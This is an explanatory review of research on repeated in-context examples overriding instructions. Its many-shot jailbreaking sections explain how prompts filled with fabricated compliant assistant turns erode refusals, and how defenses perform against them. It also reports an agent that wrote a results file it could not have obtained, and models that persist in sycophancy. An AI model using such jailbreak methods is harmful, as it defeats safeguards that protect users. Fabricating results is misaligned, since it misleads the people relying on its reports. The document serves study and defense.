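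In five of the conditions, the reply is always the same string. For example, the model is told to answer everything with "USA", but every earlier reply is "EU". In eight others, the model has to write a full response, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies translated theirs into French. These two groups correspond to verbatim repetition and varied examples of one behaviour. The table shows seven of the models. The averages cover all twelve conversation lengths tested, half of which were eight exchanges or fewer, so they give considerable weight to short conversations.

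| Model | Fixed replies: instruction followed | Contrary replies at which this fell to 50% or below | Full responses: instruction followed | Contrary replies at which this fell to 50% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
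| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

On average, the 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time when they had to give fixed replies and 43% of the time when they had to write full responses. Eleven models followed it more often with full responses, while the two Llama models followed it more often with fixed replies. For most models, then, a repeated string overrides an instruction more often than varied examples of a behaviour do.

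Full responses require the model to engage with the question, and they also vary in wording. Camassa and Shiller tried to separate these properties in three models. When the task was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word replies, the examples swayed the models about as easily as fixed strings did. When the replies were a few sentences of facts unrelated to the question, the models resisted the examples at least as well as with other full responses. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied wording helps models keep following the instruction, and suggest that heads which copy exact strings, such as induction heads, have less repeated text to copy when the wording changes. The varied replies were also longer, though, so length could explain some of the difference.

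Part of the decline may come from the growing distance between the instruction and the answer, not from the number of contrary replies.

How often models follow the instruction also depends on what it asks them to say. Against a contrary pattern, they followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, but the reverse instruction only 18% of the time. They also followed instructions to say that the earth is round more often (33%) than instructions to say that it is flat (23%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, following the agreeable or true instructions 87% of the time and the opposite ones 6% of the time. Camassa and Shiller interpret this as stronger resistance to the pattern when an instruction fits the model's trained values. But reversing the instruction also reverses the pattern, so Opus may simply have had a prior for the friendly or true sentence strong enough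 to outweigh whichever opposed it, the instruction or the examples.

### When the instruction is the mistake

Camassa and Shiller count following the instruction as success, but sometimes the examples are a better guide to what the user wants. A company may have its own name for a familiar operation, or a user may choose the wrong symbol for one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses prompts whose examples show a task the model can already perform, but whose instruction was never paired with that task in training.

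Their theory extends the Bayesian account. Each of the N examples supplies evidence for the right task at a rate α, while the misleading instruction shifts the odds towards other tasks. In simplified form, the bound on the error is:

error ≲ β · exp(−αN + cost of the instruction)

Here β combines the factors that don't depend on the number of examples. If the instruction provides 6 nats of evidence against the examples' task and each example provides 0.4 nats for it, the two cancel at 15 examples, and further examples then reduce the bound exponentially. Repeating the instruction before every example doesn't increase the 6 nats, because the copies count as one piece of evidence.

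If each example comes with a different misleading instruction, the penalties add up. At 0.3 nats each, they would cancel three quarters of the evidence from the examples. At 0.5 nats each, every further example would make the bound worse. The theory describes an idealized predictor, so applying it to a real model requires a separate bound on how far the model departs from that predictor.

Tong and colleagues tested how consistent and varying errors in a prompt affect Qwen3-235B, using 1 to 50 solved additions as examples. In one version, they replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers. In another, they replaced each example's plus sign with a randomly chosen multiplication, division or minus sign. They measured how much the log-probability of each correct digit changed as they added examples. With the consistent wrong sign, the changes were large at first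 and then faded, as if the model had learned to treat the sign as addition. With varying signs, the log-probabilities kept jumping even after many examples. The test used a single question and measured stability instead of accuracy, so the results fit the theory but don't test the rates it predicts.

Examples that fit several tasks, like the one about coffee, provide little evidence of which task to perform. When Tong and colleagues had Qwen3-235B match countries to sports, it was 20% accurate with eight ambiguous examples and 60% accurate with eight that identified the rule. The number of examples therefore only partly indicates how strongly they compete with an instruction.

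### One sentence against an instruction

A model may follow even a single contrary example if the instruction allows for it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They then asked it to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 ordered word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute ("letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

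Adding one sentence between the instruction and the question could reverse this. When the added sentence was "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse", but its preference hardly changed when the sentence was "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word as the instruction requires. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect.

The model may have interpreted the prompt sensibly, even though this looks like a serious failure. If "letter" means mouse, "mouse" can also keep its usual meaning. The instruction doesn't rule that out, and the inserted sentence shows that the writer still uses the word that way.

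Another reversal is harder to justify. When the instruction was to read "mouse" as "letter", inserting the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" made the model complete a sentence about the mail with "letter" again, even though the inserted sentence used that word for an animal. In both reversals, the inserted sentence contained the word that became more likely, so recency may have contributed. Recency can't explain every result, because in another condition "mouse" became less likely after a sentence that contained it.

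### Model size and reasoning

A model's size is a poor predictor of whether it will follow the instruction or the examples. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, three models with 70 billion parameters followed the instruction over examples with fixed replies 99%, 89% and 2% of the time. The larger of two Qwen3 models followed the instruction less often than the smaller one in both groups of conditions. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and IFBench, a test of instruction following, did not significantly predict how often models followed the instruction over fixed replies. For full responses, the correlation with IFBench was moderate (0.55) but just short of statistical significance.

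In the older contest results, too, size helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In one task, both the instruction and the examples called for repeating sentences exactly, errors included. Larger models corrected the errors more often, and in some series extra training to follow instructions made this worse. Adding examples helped at first, but the largest numbers of examples reduced accuracy again in three model series. The model's habit of writing correct English could therefore override the instruction and the examples even when they agreed.

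Reasoning before answering has a larger and more consistent effect. With reasoning turned on, the share of the time GPT-5.2 followed the instruction rose from 17% to 64% against fixed replies and from 57% to 92% when writing full responses. For Hermes-4 70B, it rose from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%, respectively. Restating the instruction while reasoning may help by bringing it close to the answer, but Hermes-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about what to do and still gave the reply from the pattern.

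Longer reasoning can also make a model more likely to be distracted. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in prompts that also contained irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest.

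Asking a model whether it will follow the examples or the instruction is an unreliable way to find out. When Camassa and Shiller asked models this before the final question, the models predicted their own behaviour correctly 83.5% of the time. Always predicting that they would follow the pattern in the examples would have been nearly as accurate, because they did so in about 73% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow its instruction 14% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time.

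These results suggest that most of Camassa and Shiller's 13 models would probably copy the sentence about the train when the prompt asks for French and shows twenty copied sentences. On tasks with full responses, ten of the models had fallen to following the instruction half the time or less by the sixteenth contrary reply. Copying is also easier than translating into the wrong language. A model that reasons first would have a much better chance of answering in French.

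## What happens when the repeated examples show harmful behaviour?

Repeated examples can also compete with a refusal that the model learned in post-training. In the founding study of this conflict, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to 256 exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, added a new question, and measured whether the model misbehaved too. Earlier researchers had tried only a few examples. Hundreds of long examples would not have fitted in a typical context window at the start of 2023, which held about 4,000 tokens according to Anthropic's own account of the study, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

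### From 5 examples to 256

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of misbehaviour. The first was complying with requests for help with harmful activities, such as spreading disinformation. The second was showing traits such as psychopathy in answers to yes-or-no questions. The third was replying to harmless questions with insults, as the assistant did in the examples. They ran the psychopathy test on five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Most of the other experiments used only Claude 2.0.

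The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to requests in four categories. An automatic classifier, which was about 98% accurate on a set that the researchers labelled by hand, classified the answers as harmful or harmless.

| Examples | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
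| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their results as showing no effect with 5 examples and a consistent effect with 256. "Consistent" slightly overstates the effect for these requests, since Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to between 27% and 61% of them after 205 examples. But the rates of harmful answers were still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens.

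Other behaviours needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy test, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time after more than 128 examples. That test requires only a yes or no answer, which may be easier to change than a refusal.

Some members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. When given 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the most successful earlier method in the benchmark.

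### The power law

With few examples, the rate of harmful answers is too close to zero to show a trend, so Anil and colleagues also measured the NLL of a harmful response. On every kind of misbehaviour they tested, its average followed a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot with intercept log C and slope −α.

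Suppose that C is 20 nats, α is 0.3 and K is zero. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 nats | 1 in 485 million |
| 10 | 10.0 nats | 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 5.0 nats | 1 in 150 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 nats | 1 in 12 |

Halving the NLL takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many examples.

Suppose a developer raises C by 20%, to 24 nats. The response becomes 55 times less likely after one example, but it takes only about 1.8 times as many examples (1.2^(1/0.3)) to reach any given NLL. Halving α to 0.15 while leaving C at 20 nats would do much more. Each halving of the NLL would then take about a hundred times as many examples, and after 1,000 examples the response would have a probability of 1 in 1,200 instead of 1 in 12. Raising K would also help, because K limits the probability however many examples there are. With a K of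 5 nats, the probability could never exceed 0.7%.

The formula can't describe a question asked without examples, because it gives an infinite NLL in that case. Anil and colleagues found that the bounded power law fits better when n is small.

The NLL is also limited because it measures how likely one particular wording is, rather than the chance of a harmful answer in general. For answers several sentences long, it came to hundreds of nats. Examples make the style and layout of such an answer easier to predict as well as its content, so the NLL can fall a long way while the model remains just as likely to refuse.

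### Larger models and more varied examples

Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of misbehaviour, because their curves fell faster. This fits the idea that larger models are better at learning from context in general.

However, whether larger models learn faster from examples seems to depend on the task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, one slope fit the results for every model size on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, although larger models had a lower NLL throughout. One slope did not fit every size on the psychopathy test.

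The variety of the examples mattered too. When the final request was about deception, examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but a set covering every category except deception worked as well as one that included it.

Task selection offers a natural explanation. A prompt full of discriminatory answers fits the narrow task of writing discriminatory text, which has no bearing on a request about deception. Examples from several categories fit no single narrow task, but they do fit the broader task of complying with whatever the user asks.

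Relevance still mattered when the examples were varied. In most categories, leaving out examples of the kind of behaviour requested made the prompt less effective, though it still became more effective as the number of examples grew. On HarmBench, examples from the same category as the request raised the success rate, especially when there were few examples.

### Do harmless tasks follow the same law?

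Anil and colleagues tested the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions about logic, common sense and general knowledge to see whether the power law held only for misbehaviour. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the expected answers also followed power laws. The researchers see this as some evidence that jailbreaking with many examples uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the vulnerability could also make a model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

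A shared shape is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because quite different processes can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified model:

1. An attention head takes a summary of each example and averages the summaries. The examples influence the answer only through this average.
2. With n randomly chosen examples, the average misses its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, in a random direction.
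3. The probability of a harmful answer changes smoothly with the average. Over many prompts, small misses in opposite directions cancel, which leaves an effect proportional to the square of the miss, or 1/n.

The gap between the expected probability and its limit therefore follows a power law with an exponent of 1, shrinking as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In this model, further examples only make the average less noisy, whereas in the Bayesian account they add evidence for a task. A third process also gives a 1/n curve. As the examples take up more of the attention, the attention sink at the first token receives a smaller share.

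Measurements of a model's internal activity offer more direct evidence. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity at the last token of a harmful question as they increased the number of examples before it from 1 to 16. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this activity at first resembled the activity for harmful questions, then moved step by step towards the activity for harmless ones. Chen and colleagues compare this drift to the effect of fine-tuning the model on the harmful examples and support the comparison with an approximate derivation. But each added example also made the prompt longer, so the drift alone doesn't show that the examples' content caused it.

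### The number of examples or the length of the prompt?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, argue that prompt length is the main reason many-shot attacks succeed. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, they assembled sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples that each filled 128,000 tokens. The success rate followed prompt length much more closely than the number of examples.

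The content of the examples mattered surprisingly little. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better in the Llama models. Meaningless text had a similar effect. Varying the examples did not consistently help. In the Llama models, copies of a single exchange worked better than 512 different harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the model is inferring a task from the examples.

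These results appear to contradict those of Anil and colleagues, but the two studies used different prompts. Most of the tests by Kim and colleagues opened with an adversarial instruction meant to override the model's safeguards. When they used an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted. Their main results therefore show how well an adversarial instruction works in prompts of different lengths. Anil and colleagues' standard prompts had no such instruction, so the examples had to produce the harmful behaviour by themselves. Harmless text can't demonstrate compliance with harmful requests, but it could plausibly weaken a model's resistance to an instruction that demands compliance.

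The models also had different training. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot jailbreaking, whereas Claude 2.0 came out before the study that described the method. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning and found that harmful examples raised the success rate but harmless ones did not, as Anil and colleagues would predict. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Post-training may have weakened the effect of the examples in the newer models and left an effect of prompt length.

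The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers and found that Llama-3.1-8B's success rate stayed near zero at most prompt lengths, even though the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful responses fell steadily as examples were added. A power law in NLL therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt will ever elicit harmful answers. But Anil and colleagues also counted harmful answers and found large increases, so the metric can't explain all of the disagreement.

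Length alone can't explain Anil and colleagues' results either. With the same number of examples in each prompt, discriminatory examples failed on requests about deception while a mixture of other examples succeeded. A long prompt might make a model less likely to refuse, but it is hard to see why length would make it insult someone who asked about guitars, so the model must have taken that behaviour from the examples. However, Anil and colleagues didn't hold length constant when they changed the number of examples, so length may have added to the effect.

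The evidence that prompt length matters also has weaknesses. The success rate is based on 50 requests, so each one changes it by 2 percentage points. The rate also tended to peak in fairly short prompts, decline, and then rise again near the maximum length, where a model may be less reliable at everything.

Other work suggests that length or position can matter separately from content. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) finds that the position of a request in a long, harmless context affects whether a model refuses it. In initial tests, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came within a long history of other steps.

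The most likely explanation is that both effects exist and their sizes depend on the model. To measure them separately, researchers would have to vary the number of examples and the length independently, as Kim and colleagues did, but without an adversarial instruction.

### Who could exploit this?

The original form of many-shot jailbreaking requires control over the earlier turns of a conversation. Developers have this control when they send prompts through a programming interface, but Anil and colleagues point out that the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't let users insert replies the assistant never gave. The person best placed to use the method is therefore someone with developer access who wants harmful answers for themselves, rather than an outsider who can only add a web page or document to someone else's prompt.

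Someone who wants a harmful answer also needs examples, but they don't necessarily have to be of the same kind as the request. The finding about variety matters for security because a method that always required matching examples would be of little use to people who lacked the dangerous knowledge they were asking for.

Anthropic told other developers about the vulnerability before publishing the study and added some protections to its own systems. Later models seem more resistant to the basic method. Chen and colleagues report success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples, which is within the range for Claude 2.0 with the same number. But longer prompts may have added little, since the rates with 256 examples were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different requests and judges.

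*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples written as plain questions and answers never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but the same content often succeeded when the researchers presented it differently.

Developers of more recent models describe resistance to jailbreaks in broader terms. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. These statements don't include a rate for each number of examples, which a comparison with the power law would need.

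### Warnings, refusal examples and classifiers

The surest way to stop many-shot jailbreaking is to shorten the context window, but this would also stop people from using long documents or giving the model many legitimate examples. Anil and colleagues instead tried two changes to the prompt. One adds a warning before and after the prompt that the question may be an attempt to trick the model. The other puts 20 examples of refusals at the beginning.

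With 205 harmful examples, the warnings cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while the refusal examples cut it only to 54%. It is not clear how broadly these figures apply, because the main text says they are for requests about deception, but the appendix describes a test on 256 requests from all categories. The researchers also did not test whether the warnings make a model less useful. A cautious message on every prompt could easily lead a model to refuse harmless questions.

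The warnings may have worked better than the refusals partly because one warning came right before the answer, while 205 contrary examples came after the refusals. Chen and colleagues tested whether position matters by adding one refusal example to prompts with 32 harmful ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer.

| Position of the refusal example | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
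| No refusal example | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final question | 4.2% |

One example of a refusal at the end of the prompt outweighed 32 examples of compliance. This fits the recency effects seen in other conflicts between examples and instructions.

Chen and colleagues argue instead that this happens because the refusal example pushes the model's internal representation of the harmful question back to where it was before the drift. This can't be right as stated, because an example that comes after the question can't change how the model has already represented it. The example can only affect the tokens that follow, including the answer.

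Chen and colleagues tested whether the refusal example made the models less useful. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on seven benchmarks from 33.9 to 33.6. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model's refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a similar test doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

Some of the figures for undefended models are inconsistent. The success rate for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples is 39.5% in one part of the study and 22% in another, where it reaches 39.5% only with 256 examples. It is therefore uncertain how much the refusal example lowers the success rate, although the rate with it was low in every test.

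Developers can also classify and modify prompts before the model receives them. Anthropic had more success with this than with fine-tuning the model to refuse, which only delayed the harmful answers. A classifier is a second model that checks for signs of misuse, and it can block a request without changing how the main model learns from examples. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the two models' system card, Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added.

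Whether harmful answers are caused by the number of examples or the length of the prompt matters for the design of classifiers. A classifier that searches prompts for harmful examples would miss a prompt made long with harmless text. One that checks the model's answers would not have this weakness, since a harmful answer looks the same in either case.

### When narrow bad advice spreads

In all these attacks, the model does roughly what the examples showed. A few examples can also have a wider effect. In emergent misalignment, a model picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaves on unrelated questions. Researchers first found this in models fine-tuned on bad examples, and later produced it with examples in the prompt alone.

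In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what causes the effect in context. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other topics. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, forming a pattern for the model to continue. In the other, the same text appeared as documents for the model to consult. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of Gemini's answers was misaligned.

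Fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned when the advice came as documents, but the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports when it came as examples. All ten sets of advice on each topic showed this difference. The difference was almost as large on a stricter set of 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For example, when someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people if it had seen the documents, but recommended cutting off the person's existing social support to force them to adapt if it had seen the examples.

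The harmful text was the same in both conditions, so exposure to it can't be the whole cause. Liu and colleagues tested whether the question-and-answer format was responsible and found that it had no effect when they labelled the exchanges as bad examples or as other people's cases. But explicitly asking the model to continue in the same style raised the rate for the financial documents from 0% to 68%.

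On the stricter questions, the model that was asked to continue gave misaligned answers 54% of the time after harmful documents and never after safe documents of the same length. It needed both a harmful pattern and a reason to treat that pattern as its own task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same result, since a model that obeys a request to imitate bad advice will give bad advice.

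Experiments with harmful examples give further evidence that text in the context is not all equivalent. A model may respond quite differently to harmful exchanges in a document than to the same exchanges presented as an assistant's earlier replies, as they were in the many-shot experiments. This limits what an outsider can achieve by planting a document. Liu and colleagues had the model answer questions with the help of retrieved documents, about a quarter to a half of which were harmful. It gave unsafe answers to 1% of relevant questions about finance and 2.6% of those about sports. When the model was asked to continue the documents' style, the rates rose to 19% and 55%.

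Liu and colleagues found the effect in Gemini and Grok 4.1, and a weaker version in Kimi K2.5, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, even 128 examples had no consistent effect, and most of those models refused or became incoherent.

More examples didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini, either. For financial advice, it was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend. One possible reason for the weakening is that a longer run of reckless advice makes the problem easier for a model to detect, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

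A system message, which comes from a higher-ranking role, could prevent the effect. When prompts explicitly asked Gemini to continue the bad advice, 40% to 56% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers added a system message that described the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any of the four tests was misaligned. They did not try attacks designed to get around the system message.

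Of the two susceptible models, only Grok was much affected by the source of the advice. Liu and colleagues placed the same advice either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a tool, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini's rate of misaligned answers rose by about 45 percentage points in both cases. Grok's rate reached 35% for finance and 19% for sports when the advice was in the assistant's turns, but stayed below 2% when it came from a tool. Without the request to continue, the rate never exceeded 5% for either model, whichever source was used.

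## Do a model's own earlier outputs have the same effect?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the repeated text, but in ordinary use the model writes much of it. In a chat, the context includes the model's earlier replies. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor, reads a transcript of what it has already tried.

A model processes a token the same way whoever wrote it, so its own reply has the same effect as an identical reply planted in the assistant's role. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with irrelevant text. Consistent with this, the model apologized for the text in one conversation as if it had written it.

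The effect of a model's own earlier outputs is harder to measure. A model tends to produce similar outputs in similar situations, so it may repeat a mistake even when the first one is not in its context. To isolate the effect of the earlier outputs, researchers have to change them and keep everything else the same.

### A recorded failure makes the same call more likely

When an agent's tool call fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds the call and the error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. The error message is supposed to make the model less likely to repeat the call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that it made all of them more likely to repeat it.

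The main test used twelve simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each one in a set way, for example by renaming an argument. Every model therefore got the same failed calls, so differences between models can't come from their having made different mistakes. Gumaan then compared the probability of each broken call before and after the transcript included that call and its error message.

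The record raised the log-probability of the failed call by 17.4 nats on average, a factor of about 35 million. This factor overstates the effect because any exact string starts out very improbable. A more informative measure compares the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but only by 4.3 nats.

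Under greedy decoding, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models but at most 3% for the other three.

To find out why the record backfires, Gumaan also tested a transcript in which a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. This splits the effect in two:

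- copying term = log P(call, after the call and a neutral reply) − log P(call, before the attempt)
- meaning term = log P(call, after the call and an error) − log P(call, after the call and a neutral reply)

The copying term was about 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. The meaning term was about +2.8 nats, though it would have been negative if the models had used the error message as intended. It may have been positive because an error message often repeats the names of the tool and the argument.

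In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. Here the models did make some use of the error messages, which slightly reduced their tendency to repeat the failed program. But the copying term, which measures how much the presence of the failed program increased that tendency, was typically about 61 times as large as the effect of the messages.

Further failures strengthened the effect, but by less each time. In the two models Gumaan used for this test, a second record of the same failed call added 3.3 nats to the effect of the first, making the call about 28 times as probable. A third record added 0.7 nats, which roughly doubled the probability. This self-reinforcement occurred even though an error message followed every copy of the call.

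Rewriting the error message had no detectable effect, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call inside the message, as many programming tools do, made the model about twice as likely to repeat the call.

### Describing, deleting or forbidding the failed call

If the text of the call causes most of the problem, leaving it out should help. Gumaan replaced the call and its error message with a short description of the tool's name and the kind of error, which removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from omitting the call, not from the description's wording. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not change the probability of repetition.

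Gumaan then had one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself, with up to six steps for each, so this time the failed calls were the model's own. One remedy, a ban, stopped the decoding program from completing any string that had already failed.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
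| Also instruct the model not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Describe the failure instead | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Record it, but ban the string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Describe it and ban the string | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the attempt caused by far the most repetition. It restores the exact context that led to the mistake, and a model under greedy decoding always gives the same output in the same context. Random sampling would add variation, so this result may not carry over to agents that use it.

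Describing the failure and banning the string both reduced repetition, but neither increased the number of tasks solved. A model that avoids a wrong call still has to find the right one. In one run with the ban, the model made the same wrong call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In another 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary sentences when it should have called a tool.

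The instruction is the odd case because it raised success without changing the probability of repetition in the earlier test. The model succeeded on four more tasks out of 24, and Gumaan does not identify the cause. Gumaan also concludes that the instruction doesn't reduce repetition, but the free-running results are too imprecise to establish this. In a task-by-task comparison, repetition fell by 17 percentage points with the instruction and by 14 with the description, but neither drop was statistically significant.

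### Do larger models repeat failed calls?

In the SmolLM2 family, the effect of the record fell from 23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to 13.9 nats at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model can move this point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against using it as a forecast.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that many of them often failed to repeat a call when they should have. In the tests, the right response to a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, was to repeat the call. When the error was recorded in the usual way, five of the six models in the first experiment did so in at most 37% of cases. This shows that a recorded failure needn't lead to a loop. It doesn't rule out a copying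 effect, because the experiments measured what the models did next, not how the record changed the probability of the failed call.

Larger models could still persist when they should have stopped. In a small test with six coding tasks, a data service refused access. Qwen3-32B sent it 3.8 requests per task on average, and in half the runs it wrote a file of results that it couldn't have obtained. When the program added a user message explaining that retrying would not help, the model sent one request, reported the problem every time and never wrote the file.

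Where such a message appears can matter more than its content. When the transcript recorded unfixable errors as usual, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of them. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed exchange and added a note about it to the user's original request, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note included the call's arguments and advice not to retry. When they kept the failed exchange and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Removing a failed call can therefore worsen a large model's behavior too, even when the prompt still describes the failure.

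Repetition also occurs in commercial models. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3 Flash planned one step at a time, it repeated at least one call exactly in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks, often after a call had failed or returned nothing. Planning further ahead cut the rate to 1.9% on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other. The pattern was weaker in the other models tested. *SciAgentGym* (2026) analyzes 6,617 errors by agents using scientific tools and finds that weaker models tended to stay in loops, while the best ones got out of them.

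These results suggest that loops become less common as models improve, but not that size alone prevents them. They also don't show whether the copying effect disappears in better models, or whether it remains but another action becomes more likely than repeating the failed call.

### How history holds a model in a behaviour

A model may also continue its earlier behaviour in a chat, where there are no failed calls. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination (giving false answers). They gave three models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, sequences of related questions and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour.

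Simhi and colleagues' measure adds two probabilities: that a behaviour continues if the last reply showed it, and that it stays absent if the last reply did not. If a model refuses 70% of requests regardless of its last reply, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. A higher total means that replies tend to resemble the one before. Averaged over the models, the total was about 1.6 for refusal, 1.1 to 1.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for hallucination. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar totals for sycophancy and hallucination, but the researchers did not test them on refusal.

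These totals exaggerate the influence of history because the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model is likely to refuse two similar harmful requests even if it answers each one separately. When they shuffled the questions, the effect mostly disappeared. They interpret this as evidence that history matters only in a coherent conversation, but the same thing would happen if the effect came mostly from the similarity of neighboring questions.

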